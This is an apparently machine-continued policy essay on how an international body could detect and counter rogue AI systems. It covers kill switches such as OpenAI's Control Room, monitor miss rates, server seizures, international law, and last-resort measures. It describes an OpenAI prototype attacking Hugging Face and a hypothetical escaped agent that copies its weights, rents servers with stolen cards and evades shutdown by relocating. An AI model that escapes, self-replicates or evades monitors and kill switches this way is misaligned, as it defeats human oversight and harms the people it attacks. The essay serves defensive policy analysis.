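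A more ambitious approach is to rebuild important systems so that cleverness helps an attacker less. Gruetzemacher builds on a 2025 RAND framework that bases protections on physical and mathematical limits, which even a superhuman system cannot get around. An attacker would then have to rely on methods with a good chance of failure or discovery, such as persuading people. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that success would protect against misuse as well as loss of control, and against open-weight models too. The benefits would be large, but rebuilding takes years and cannot help a hospital that is already under attack.

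Most of the body's work would probably be repairs and warnings. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of economies that use AI widely. He means incidents that cost millions to billions of dollars, well short of a catastrophe.

### Asking the operator to switch the system off

The developer of a model, or the cloud company whose machines it runs on, can often stop it faster than anyone else. The developer can end the job, and the cloud company can close the account. The defence body would need only the company's agreement, but it would have to give the company good enough evidence to act on.

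Even a willing developer may find it hard to shut down a system completely. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down the service that ran software containers for its training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Finding and stopping the last version of the prototype took another nine days, as the previous section described. In November OpenAI announced a central system for such shutdowns. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

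*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room stops a job. Each job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still valid. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system cancels the number. OpenAI put the check in this software because researchers constantly change the code of their own jobs, whereas only a few programs run the models. The job's own program may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes, but it gets no more output from the model. The 35 seconds come from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so that the service doesn't have to answer every request anew.

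If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. When OpenAI announced the system, this protection covered research on frontier models and was due to cover the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside the system, a problem it had in July.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or system decides to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September, describes an earlier step in which an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The agents in the Hugging Face attack averaged about 160 actions an hour, which is one or two in 35 seconds and about 80 in half an hour. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more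 than a day before the breach. If so, staff could have taken the full half-hour and still paused the activity in time, but CIOL found no independent test results and no figures on how often false alarms had stopped a job.

Other monitors miss many attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitor caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed to be difficult to detect, so the figures don't show how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour. But a shutdown system acts on what the monitor reports, so even a fast one won't stop an attack that the monitor misses.

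MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells businesses a different kind of switch, called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials that an agent needs to reach other systems. An operator can stop a single request or, in an emergency, everything on a customer's account. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That claim applies to agents that depend on the blocked credentials, and an agent that has stolen other credentials would be less affected.

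Shutting a model down also harms people who were using it properly. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* mentions critical services that depend on AI, and asks whether the software's seller or its customer should have the final say. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, which may make the payment after the agent has stopped. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may have to cut an agent's network access and its links to the machines running the model.

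The developer's own costs may be bearable. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, their allocation of chips fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed chips went to other models. A developer that stops one model can therefore keep most of its machines busy, which should make it easier to agree to a request to stop.

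The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to halt them. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that in September the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. The complaint in the title is about systems built in the United States, but it applies to any national switch, because a country's law can't oblige developers beyond its reach to install one. Such a law also gives an international body no right to use the switch.

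None of these company systems can stop a model whose weights somebody has copied to other machines. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Refusing to renew the licences of machines running a stolen model could then, in principle, stop it. Countries would have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced chips and protect it against sophisticated tampering, and older chips without it would still work.

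### Seizing servers under national law

If the companies refuse, or the system has rented machines under false names, the police can seize the machines. The defence body would give its evidence to the police in each country, who would ask their own courts for warrants and then act together. This requires each government's consent, and usually a judge's.

Police have taken over botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. One of the largest was Emotet, which its operators rented out to other criminals as a way into victims' systems. In January 2021, police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of its servers. The EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinated the operation. The US Justice Department said Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers.

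The police also had to deal with the infected computers, most of whose owners did not know anything was wrong. They sent the computers a replacement file through Emotet's update channel, without asking the 1.6 million owners. The file cut the computers off from the criminals and removed Emotet on 25 April. Few people complained, but the operation shows how quickly a seizure that eight governments agreed to can turn into an action on private computers in many other countries.

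The Emotet takedown is an encouraging precedent because eight countries, with different courts and police forces, acted at the same time and kept the plan secret. It is less encouraging on speed, because German investigators had been working on the case since 2018 and the takedown didn't happen until January 2021. Criminals rebuilt the network that November using another botnet.

Emotet's infected computers waited for orders from a limited number of servers, so anyone who took over those servers could control the network. An AI agent would be harder to stop in this respect, because copies that carry their own weights need no orders and any one of them can start again on its own. But it would be easier to track down, because a frontier model needs powerful specialised chips, which few home computers have. The police would be looking for perhaps dozens or hundreds of expensive machines, and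 commercial providers would own most of them and have records of who was paying.

Seizing hardware cuts off other customers who share it, and switching off a machine can destroy evidence in its memory. A seizure can also come too late. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, helps its members preserve records quickly through contact points available around the clock. Formal requests for legal help between countries still often take months, and neither China nor Russia has joined the treaty.

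### Disabling a system without its host's consent

If a government refuses to act, someone else could break into the computers from abroad and delete the model, corrupt it or cut off its network access. As in any intrusion, the attacker needs a way in and may choose the wrong machine. The AI system may also move to another computer if it notices the attempt. The attack could damage other data on the same server, such as a hospital's records, and the host state might mistake the intrusion for the start of a larger attack.

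Gruetzemacher observes that countering an AI system entrenched around the world will require either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty. He leaves the geopolitics aside, but it is central for the defence body because international law gives a state few grounds for such an intrusion and an international organisation even fewer.

Consent is the simplest legal ground for an operation on a state's territory, because a state that agrees to the operation cannot afterwards call it a violation. Member states could consent in advance, in the treaty that founds the body, with limits on what the body may interfere with and a duty to notify the host state. The treaty would not bind a country that refused to sign it. A cloud company's permission does not replace the state's consent, because the company cannot consent on the state's behalf.

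If a state has not consented to action against an AI system on its territory, the first legal problem is sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. Governments disagree about what sovereignty forbids online. The UK has held since 2018 that it does not by itself prohibit cyber operations, although coercive interference in another state's affairs is unlawful. France's armed forces ministry took a much stricter view in 2019, saying that penetrating French systems can by itself violate French sovereignty. Deleting a rogue AI agent from a server in Paris without France's consent might therefore be lawful in the UK's view but unlawful in France's.

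When a state breaks a legal obligation to another, the injured state may sometimes respond with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. A countermeasure must aim to bring the other state back to lawful conduct. It must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible where possible. The injured state must normally first demand that the other state comply, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

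These conditions do not fit a rogue AI well. If an agent escapes from a private company and rents a server in another country, its actions are not that country's, so the host country may have done nothing wrong. But in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A government that receives good evidence of the agent and does nothing may therefore breach this duty. This makes attribution a legal matter as well as a technical one. Governments still disagree about how strictly the duty applies online.

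Necessity is another ground, and it does not require the host state to have done anything wrong. A state can invoke it only when nothing else will protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and only if its action would not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A state that contributed to the situation cannot invoke necessity. A government whose own agency had lost control of the AI agent would therefore have a weak case, and one that had merely failed to supervise a private laboratory might have to argue about how much it had contributed.

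All these rights belong to states. The law is much less settled on whether an international organisation can take countermeasures against a country that isn't a member, and organisations can invoke necessity in fewer circumstances than states can. In practice, the defence body would probably supply evidence and tools, and a government would decide whether to use them and take responsibility. This would protect the body from some legal trouble, but it would also depend on whichever government was willing to act, and the targeted country would see it as less neutral.

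The UN Security Council could solve most of these problems. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can order measures that bind every member state, including the interruption of communications under Article 41 of the UN Charter, and it can authorise force under Article 42. In 1991 it set up a special commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, so it could presumably give a similar task to a defence body. But a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Most frontier AI comes from two of these countries, the United States and China. The Council is therefore least likely to act when a permanent member has something to hide or protect.

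### Measures that damage everyone

Suppose the system has already spread around the world and threatens to cause a catastrophe within days. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that would compete with the rogue system or hunt it. The paper uses "rogue AI" only for cases of loss of control.

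Vermeer chose options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He left out cutting power to data centres, isolating parts of a network, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI, so the paper doesn't cover most of what a defence body would do. He calls the analysis preliminary, and it relies on reasoning from published research because nobody can test the options. Gruetzemacher was one of his two peer reviewers, so their work is not entirely independent.

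A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At the standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts. But a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field inside to about a tenth, and large data centres may well be among the better-protected buildings. Each explosion also produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere takes time to recover between them.

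The pulse would harm the defenders at least as much. It could bring down electricity grids while the AI survived in shielded machines or restored itself from backups. The pulse would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable. He adds that cutting power to a data centre or region would probably be better if the targets are known.

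The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. One of the three methods Vermeer considers is to make the biggest network operators withdraw the routing information that tells traffic where to go. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems would try to undo the change. Another method is to shut down the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This is more manageable because only twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep local copies of the information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

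The remaining way to stop internet traffic is to disconnect cables and the exchanges where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would still carry some. Vermeer considers complete physical disconnection impossible in the time available.

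Hospitals, banks and power stations all rely on the internet, so a shutdown would cause enormous harm even if it worked. It would also only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from the remaining machines by other means, without the internet to organise the work. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing society for such measures, for example with secure supplies of food and medicine. This preparation reduces the harm a shutdown does, and leaders are more likely to order one when they need it if they know that people can survive it. It could also make them too willing to order one.

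### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's remaining option is software to counter the rogue AI on the computers it has occupied. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue system. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for and delete copies of the rogue system. Both would need to break into computers, and both are so far only ideas. He thinks such software is more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and it would do less damage to infrastructure.

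The vermin would have to alter themselves to survive in new environments, and people would want a way to remove them afterwards. But the rogue AI could discover and use a built-in off switch. To defeat a rogue AI that acts freely, the hunter may need the same freedom, and a guardrail strict enough to control it may make it too weak to win. Vermeer considers it possible that no hunter can be both effective and controllable.

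He also gives a reason for optimism. A rogue AI has to get computing power by breaking into machines whose owners resist, while the hunter could have whole data centres. If ability depends largely on computing power, that advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control.

This is the most concrete version of a claim on which Bengio built his proposal, that it is logical to use smarter-than-human help against a smarter-than-human enemy. There are good reasons to accept it. A rogue system would face people with AI of their own, not just the defences of 2023, and it may lose if their AI is nearly as capable and much more plentiful. For this to work, the defenders' AI must be trustworthy and not far behind, and defending must not be much harder than attacking.

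Bengio doubts that these conditions will always hold. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he agrees that a large and diverse set of AI systems of comparable intelligence should help against a rogue one, but says that they must first be safe and that he would not rely on them alone. He worries most that somebody will find an improved method that produces a sudden jump in ability. For a while, nobody but the discoverer would have a defensive AI of comparable ability.

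An AI system used to counter a dangerous one could itself become dangerous, as Bengio acknowledges. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to this concern, since it grew out of a test of hacking skills that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards. Such a system would need the same skills, and its operators would deliberately send it into other people's computers.

Both sides are right about different tasks. An AI system that searches software for flaws or writes repairs can hand its results to people, who decide what to do with them. It can be extremely capable without access to a stranger's computer. Hugging Face used AI agents this way to read its logs, and Bengio's later Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own, is meant for similar work. A hunter has to act by itself inside hostile machines, so the reply applies fully to it. The hard cases are attacks that move faster than people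 can approve a response. Defenders would then have to give the AI some freedom to act, and it would be wise to limit that freedom to their own networks.

### One agent in four countries

Suppose an AI agent has copied its own weights out of a company's laboratory. It has used stolen payment details to rent servers in countries A, B, C and D, and runs ten copies of itself in each. The copies are breaking into hospital computer systems in several other countries. The governments of A, B and C want to help. D's government says that a lawful customer is renting the servers and that the accusation comes from its rivals.

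The defence body can warn the hospitals within hours, without needing anyone's permission. It also contacts the developer, which can explain what hardware the model needs and how to recognise the model. This helps cloud companies look for copies that the body has missed. A system like Control Room is no use here because the copies run on other people's machines and don't send requests to the developer's servers.

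The cloud companies in A and B could close the accounts immediately. The one in C requires a court order, which takes a day. If A and B go first, the agent may notice and move its copies out of C. If they wait for C, the hospitals endure another day of attacks. In the Emotet case, the police waited until they could act together, although Emotet went on harming victims in the meantime. The right choice depends on how fast the agent can move and how much harm it does in a day, and the body would have to advise on both with little evidence.

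Suppose they wait and succeed, so that 30 of the 40 copies disappear together. The ten in D can rent new servers. If *c* is the share of copies removed and *T* is the time in which the number of copies doubles, the agent gets back to its former size after:

**time gained = T × log₂(1 / (1 − c))**

After losing three quarters of its copies, the agent has to double twice to recover. If it can double its numbers in a day, the operation has gained two days. Removing 90% would gain a little over three days, and removing 99% would gain less than a week. Slowing the copying helps more. If payment companies block the stolen cards and cloud companies check new customers who want hardware that could run the agent, the doubling time might rise from one day to ten, and removing three quarters of the copies would then gain 20 days. These numbers are invented, and real growth would be less regular, but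 the example shows why one country's refusal to cooperate matters so much and why the others can still do a lot without it.

A, B and C can also tell their own network operators to block traffic from the ten servers in D. They don't need D's consent because the blocking happens on their own territory. Other customers who share the servers' addresses will lose their connections, and the agent may get around the block by using computers elsewhere. Meanwhile, the body can offer D its evidence and suggest that D's own police examine the machines. If D is more worried about its rivals than it is eager to protect the agent, it can accept an inspection by its own people.

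A government would have trouble justifying a break-in to D's servers at this stage. D may be breaching a duty by ignoring the evidence, which could permit countermeasures, but D disputes the evidence. A plea of necessity requires that nothing else will work, and so far the block is working. A case before the Security Council would depend on D's friends among the permanent members. The electromagnetic pulse and internet shutdown that Vermeer discusses would be grossly disproportionate against ten machines at known addresses.

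If the agent gets past the block and patients begin to die, the argument from necessity becomes much stronger. Ten known servers are also a far smaller target than a system that has spread around the world, so a government might be able to delete the copies with little other damage. It would still risk retaliation from D, and an undiscovered copy might be running in a fifth country.

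## Why the body would need frontier models, and how much access is enough

The defence body could warn hospitals or ask a cloud company to close an account without a frontier model of its own. The case for giving it one rests on the harder parts of its work and has three premises:

- People cannot recognise a capability that they have never studied.
- Nobody knows whether a defence works until someone has tested it against an attacker as strong as the real one.
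- A defender whose AI is much weaker than the attacker's will lose.

If all of these are true, the body needs models about as capable as the best anyone else has. But the argument leaves out several advantages a defender may have. The defender can buy computing power that a rogue system would have to steal. The owners of systems under attack can give it access, AI developers and cloud companies may help it, and it can start preparing before an attack begins.

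### The atomic precedent

The claim that a safeguarding agency must master the technology it guards against is older than AI. In March 1946, five consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), a plan for the international control of atomic energy. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and have its own laboratories.

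The consultants rejected the idea of an agency that only policed others. Atomic technology was changing fast, and they expected such an agency to fall behind very soon and fail to recognise new dangers. Their example was the uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which were huge and used enormous amounts of power. They wrote that such plants would probably always be like this, but that no law of nature required it. An inspector who had learned to look for giant buildings could miss a smaller plant. A defence body that watches large data centres could likewise miss a training method that needs far fewer chips.

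The consultants also doubted that good scientists would take or keep a job that consisted only of inspection, so they wanted the Authority's researchers to do much of the inspecting. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had the Authority study atomic explosives too, so that it could tell where dangerous work began. The Authority would need American secrets to gain what the consultants called "technical mastery". They admitted that disclosing theoretical knowledge might help a rival build the bomb a year or so sooner. They therefore suggested releasing knowledge in stages, and thought that information about weapons research could wait until the Authority took up that work. They also warned that releasing knowledge too cautiously might prevent the Authority from ever getting started.

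Oppenheimer defended the research role before a UN committee in April 1947. His testimony, *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development* (Oppenheimer, 1947), called for one or two laboratories to study the fundamentals of atomic explosives. He said he could not feel confident in a security system that left open questions that experiments could answer. He also wanted the agency to find out whether radioactivity would reveal a hidden plant, and whether a simple method could reliably detect a distant bomb test.

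Oppenheimer distinguished learning what kinds of atomic explosion are possible from improving fuses and delivery systems, which he thought made sense only for someone with warlike intent. A defence body could try to draw a similar line. It would study whether an AI system can take over a hospital's network, but would not try to make the takeover faster or harder to notice. This line would be harder to keep than Oppenheimer's, because people who build detectors need stealthy attacks to test them on.

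An error in the 1946 plan supports Oppenheimer's argument. The consultants relied on "denatured" uranium and plutonium, which they thought would be unsuitable for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period, notes that no such material is technically possible. By 1947 Oppenheimer said that neither he nor, as far as he knew, any American colleague could tell how useful denaturing would be. He suggested that the agency's laboratories might try to make denatured material explode. Without laboratories, the agency might have kept relying on a safeguard that did not work.

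The Authority was never created. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal at the UN, added punishments that no state could veto and a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union proposed instead that states first destroy all atomic weapons. It abstained with Poland in the final vote in December 1946, which amounted to a veto, and tested a bomb in August 1949. Milestone Documents' *J. Robert Oppenheimer* lists the main Soviet objections as UN sanctions, unlimited inspections, and the United States' intention to keep its arsenal until it alone judged the safeguards sufficient. None of these objections concerned the laboratories, so the plan's failure is weak evidence against giving an agency a research role.

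The analogy with AI has limits. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI, that knowledge of it is spread around the world, and that nuclear activity is easier to verify. The Authority would also have had a legal monopoly, so a uranium mine opened by anyone else would have been enough to raise the alarm. The defence body, by contrast, would have to pick out dangerous systems among many lawful ones. It would therefore need more expertise than the Authority, but would probably have less, because the developers would still be ahead of it.

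Oppenheimer thought controls were enforceable if they depended on where the nuclear fuel was. The IAEA works largely on this basis and develops no weapons itself, so an agency can do useful policing without mastering the most dangerous use of a technology. For AI, the nearest equivalent of fuel is advanced chips, but knowing where they are establishes only that somebody could train or run a frontier model. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also relied on delay, since a state that seized the Authority's plants would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Someone with suitable hardware can use stolen model weights almost immediately.

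### Recognising an attack and recognising a capability

Investigators can recognise many attacks without having studied the attacker's model, because stolen credentials and unusual connections leave traces whether a person or an AI system is behind them. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 attack without having seen OpenAI's prototype, and analysed the attack with an open-weight model.

An open-weight model may be good enough for much of this work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their benchmarks for investigating attacks and finding software flaws. It performed on par with leading American models. The body could run such a model on its own computers without asking a developer for permission or showing the developer victims' records.

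The claim about recognition is more convincing for capabilities that nobody has used yet. Until an attack happens, there are no logs to read, so somebody has to test the model to find out what it can do. An experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, shows how much a tester with a slightly older model can miss.

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. The AI system starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which include stealing credentials, moving between machines and figuring out how unfamiliar software works. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

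Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, in later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

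A tester who had only Opus 4.6 could have concluded in March that AI agents get about halfway through such an attack and then need human help. That conclusion would have been wrong within weeks. Average progress would have given little warning, because an agent has to get every step right to finish a long attack. If all 32 steps are equally hard and success at one does not affect the next, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes about 3% of its attempts. At 95% it finishes 19%, and at 98%, 52%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but a small gain in reliability can still turn an attack that almost always fails into one that often works.

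Ten failed attempts are also too few to prove that Opus 4.6 could never finish the attack. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. The results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

AISI's network had no staff or software defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Human experts can already carry out the attack, so the defenders knew that it was possible. But they would have missed that software could now do it unattended, so somebody could attack many networks at once.

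### Testing defences with a weaker attacker

The same experiment matters for testing defences. Suppose the body wants to know whether the protections around a hospital's patient database work. If the body's test attacker usually gets stuck halfway, it will rarely reach those protections. The test will then provide little information about them, but the hospital may take the result as evidence that they work.

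Testers can make up for a weak attacking model by giving it stolen passwords or a map of the network, or by starting it next to the database. They can also let it run for longer, or have human experts take over when it gets stuck. Such tests can exercise defences that the model could not have reached alone. They work less well when the danger is a new idea, because the testers can give the model only the help they think of.

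The developer of a stronger model could also run the test for the body. The body would then have to trust the developer's account of the result. It would have to show the developer the defence too, although Bengio wanted defensive methods kept secret. Some defences hardly need such a test. For example, if a hospital keeps backup records on disconnected disks, nobody can delete them over the internet, whichever model they use.

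So the body most needs an equally strong attacker when it tests defences that rely on detecting or outwitting an opponent, such as monitoring systems. It does not need one for every test.

### How far behind the body would be

Without special access, the body could still use the newest public models as a customer, with their safeguards on. But the best model it could run on its own computers and alter freely would be an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used an index combining many benchmarks to estimate in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The lag varies by task, and was about seven months on a visual reasoning test about assembling IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

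AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, based on two Chinese models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a test of long attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the hacking frontier even when released. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks must therefore be more than seven months. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

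The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found longer lags in its overall assessments. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) found that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

One way to judge what such a lag means is to look at how long a task a model can complete. Researchers express this as a time horizon, the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability, such as 80%. If the horizon of the best models doubles every *D* months and the body's model is *L* months behind, then:

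**frontier horizon / body's horizon = 2^(L / D)**

With a doubling time of four months, a lag of four months gives a ratio of 2, and a lag of seven months gives about 3.4. If the body's model can reliably do tasks that take an expert one hour, it may face systems that can do tasks of two to 3.4 hours. Other plausible values change the result considerably:

| Lag of the body's model | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
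|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | 4.0 times | 3.3 times | 2.0 times |

The doubling times come from AISI, which estimated eight months for hacking tasks in November 2025 and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. It estimated 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, or four if Mythos Preview is included. The calculation assumes growth is steady and the lag stays the same. It also combines lags and doubling times from different sets of tasks. AISI's own data include only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

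The formula may also understate the gap. An estimated lag shows how long ago a closed model reached the open model's current level, and the frontier may have jumped since. Using a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but that the best closed model was further ahead in raw capability. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before Mythos Preview and warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make a similar jump. These comparisons also included only closed models that outsiders could test. That excluded OpenAI's prototype, so the gap to the most dangerous system may be larger than any of these figures.

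A task that takes three times as long is not necessarily three times as dangerous. An attacker who can complete 20-hour attacks may be no more dangerous than one who can complete ten-hour attacks if every valuable system can be breached within ten hours. But if the most valuable systems take 15 hours to breach, a small difference between attackers may matter a lot.

### When a weaker defender can win

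The claim that a much weaker defender loses is the least certain part of the argument. Vermeer's point about computing power from the previous section applies here too, because a defender with a weaker model can run it many more times.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital's software has 20 flaws and each search by the body's model has a 5% chance of finding any particular one. After 60 independent searches, the chance of having found that flaw is about 95%, but the chance of having found all 20 is only 39%, and an attacker needs just one that remains. Doubling the searches to 120 raises the chance of having found all 20 to 96%. More computing power can therefore make up for much of the model's weakness if people can check each result and repair each flaw. It cannot help with a flaw that the weaker model would never find, and searches by copies of one model are not fully independent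 because the copies share the same blind spots. It therefore matters whether the stronger model is merely faster or can do something new.

Lawful access makes the search easier as well. The hospital can give the body its source code, network map and security logs, which an attacker has to discover without being noticed. The defenders can also repair a flaw, set traps or cut a connection. Against such defences, a much better model might do worse than Mythos Preview did in AISI's undefended network.

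AI developers and cloud companies can also cancel an attacker's access. This works however clever the attacker is, unless the attacker runs its own copy of a model on its own computers.

Time to prepare is the advantage that depends most on frontier access. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, and describes this lag as a preparation period. Defenders who can use the closed models can learn what they do and repair systems before anyone can download a similar model without safeguards. A body that first sees a capability in an open-weight model gets no time to prepare, because attackers can download the same model on the same day. But the period helps only against people who have to wait for open-weight models. It would not have helped against OpenAI's prototype, which attacked while still inside the company.

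The body therefore needs frontier models mainly to discover new capabilities, to use the preparation time, and to test defences that must outwit an opponent. It could do much of its repair work and log analysis with a somewhat older model. The case for equal strength is strongest for Vermeer's hunter, which would have to fight a rogue system on machines that neither side fully controls.

### Levels of access

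Access to a frontier model can mean anything from an ordinary account to a copy of the model. The table lists seven levels of access and the additional work each would allow the body to do.

| Level of access | What it adds to detection | What it adds to countering |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Finding abilities that any customer can use | Searching software for flaws and writing repairs, unless safeguards block the request |
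| Queries before release | Learning about a new ability before the public can use it | Warning owners and starting repairs early |
| Safeguards removed | Measuring what the model can do when it does not refuse | Analysing real attacks and testing defences against the model's full strength |
| Fine-tuning | Finding out what a thief or malicious user could train the model to do | Training specialised tools, such as a monitor for hospital networks |
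| View of internal activations | Looking for signs that the model is hiding an ability or has noticed a test | Building monitors that read the model's internal state as it works |
| Weights held by the body | Studying the model without the developer watching or ending the access | Rehearsing against an escaped model on a closed network, and running defences if the developer refuses to help |
| Training its own models | Experimenting with training to see how dangerous behaviour arises | Designing defensive AI for the purpose, without relying on a developer |

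Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A developer can let the body fine-tune a model and read its activations on the developer's own machines, without handing over the weights. Developers need not grant these levels of access in this order. One might let the body query an unreleased model without safeguards but refuse to let it fine-tune a model that is already on sale.

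*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) considered the problem of access early on and outlined four possible institutions. A commission would build scientific consensus, and a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop or acquire advanced systems and give its members access to them. An "AI Safety Project", modelled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN, would do research on making AI reliable and harder to misuse.

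The defence body would combine parts of the Collaborative and the Safety Project. Ho and colleagues suggested that the Collaborative's models could give experts a head start in studying likely threats from other AI systems. Its members could also use the models to repair flaws in critical infrastructure and to detect misuse. This would be especially useful if training became so cheap that many people could build dangerous models. Restricting access to frontier models would then no longer stop attackers, but defenders would still need to anticipate threats.

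Ho and colleagues treated access as a major obstacle for the Safety Project. Developers might refuse to give it, because researchers might copy the weights, use the model's outputs to imitate it, or learn how to build a similar one. Ho and colleagues therefore matched the level of access to the kind of research. They thought researchers could use an API, which lets them send queries to a model on the developer's machines, to develop tests of dangerous capabilities and methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Work on how a model functions internally would need the weights and the design, but perhaps not those of the latest and most sensitive models.

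Later experience supports the distinction. AISI, which tests closed models before their release, says that some of its work on model transparency needs access to weights and that open-weight models make such research possible. So a body could study internal activations on an older model, but its findings may not fully apply to newer models, especially those with abilities the older one lacks.

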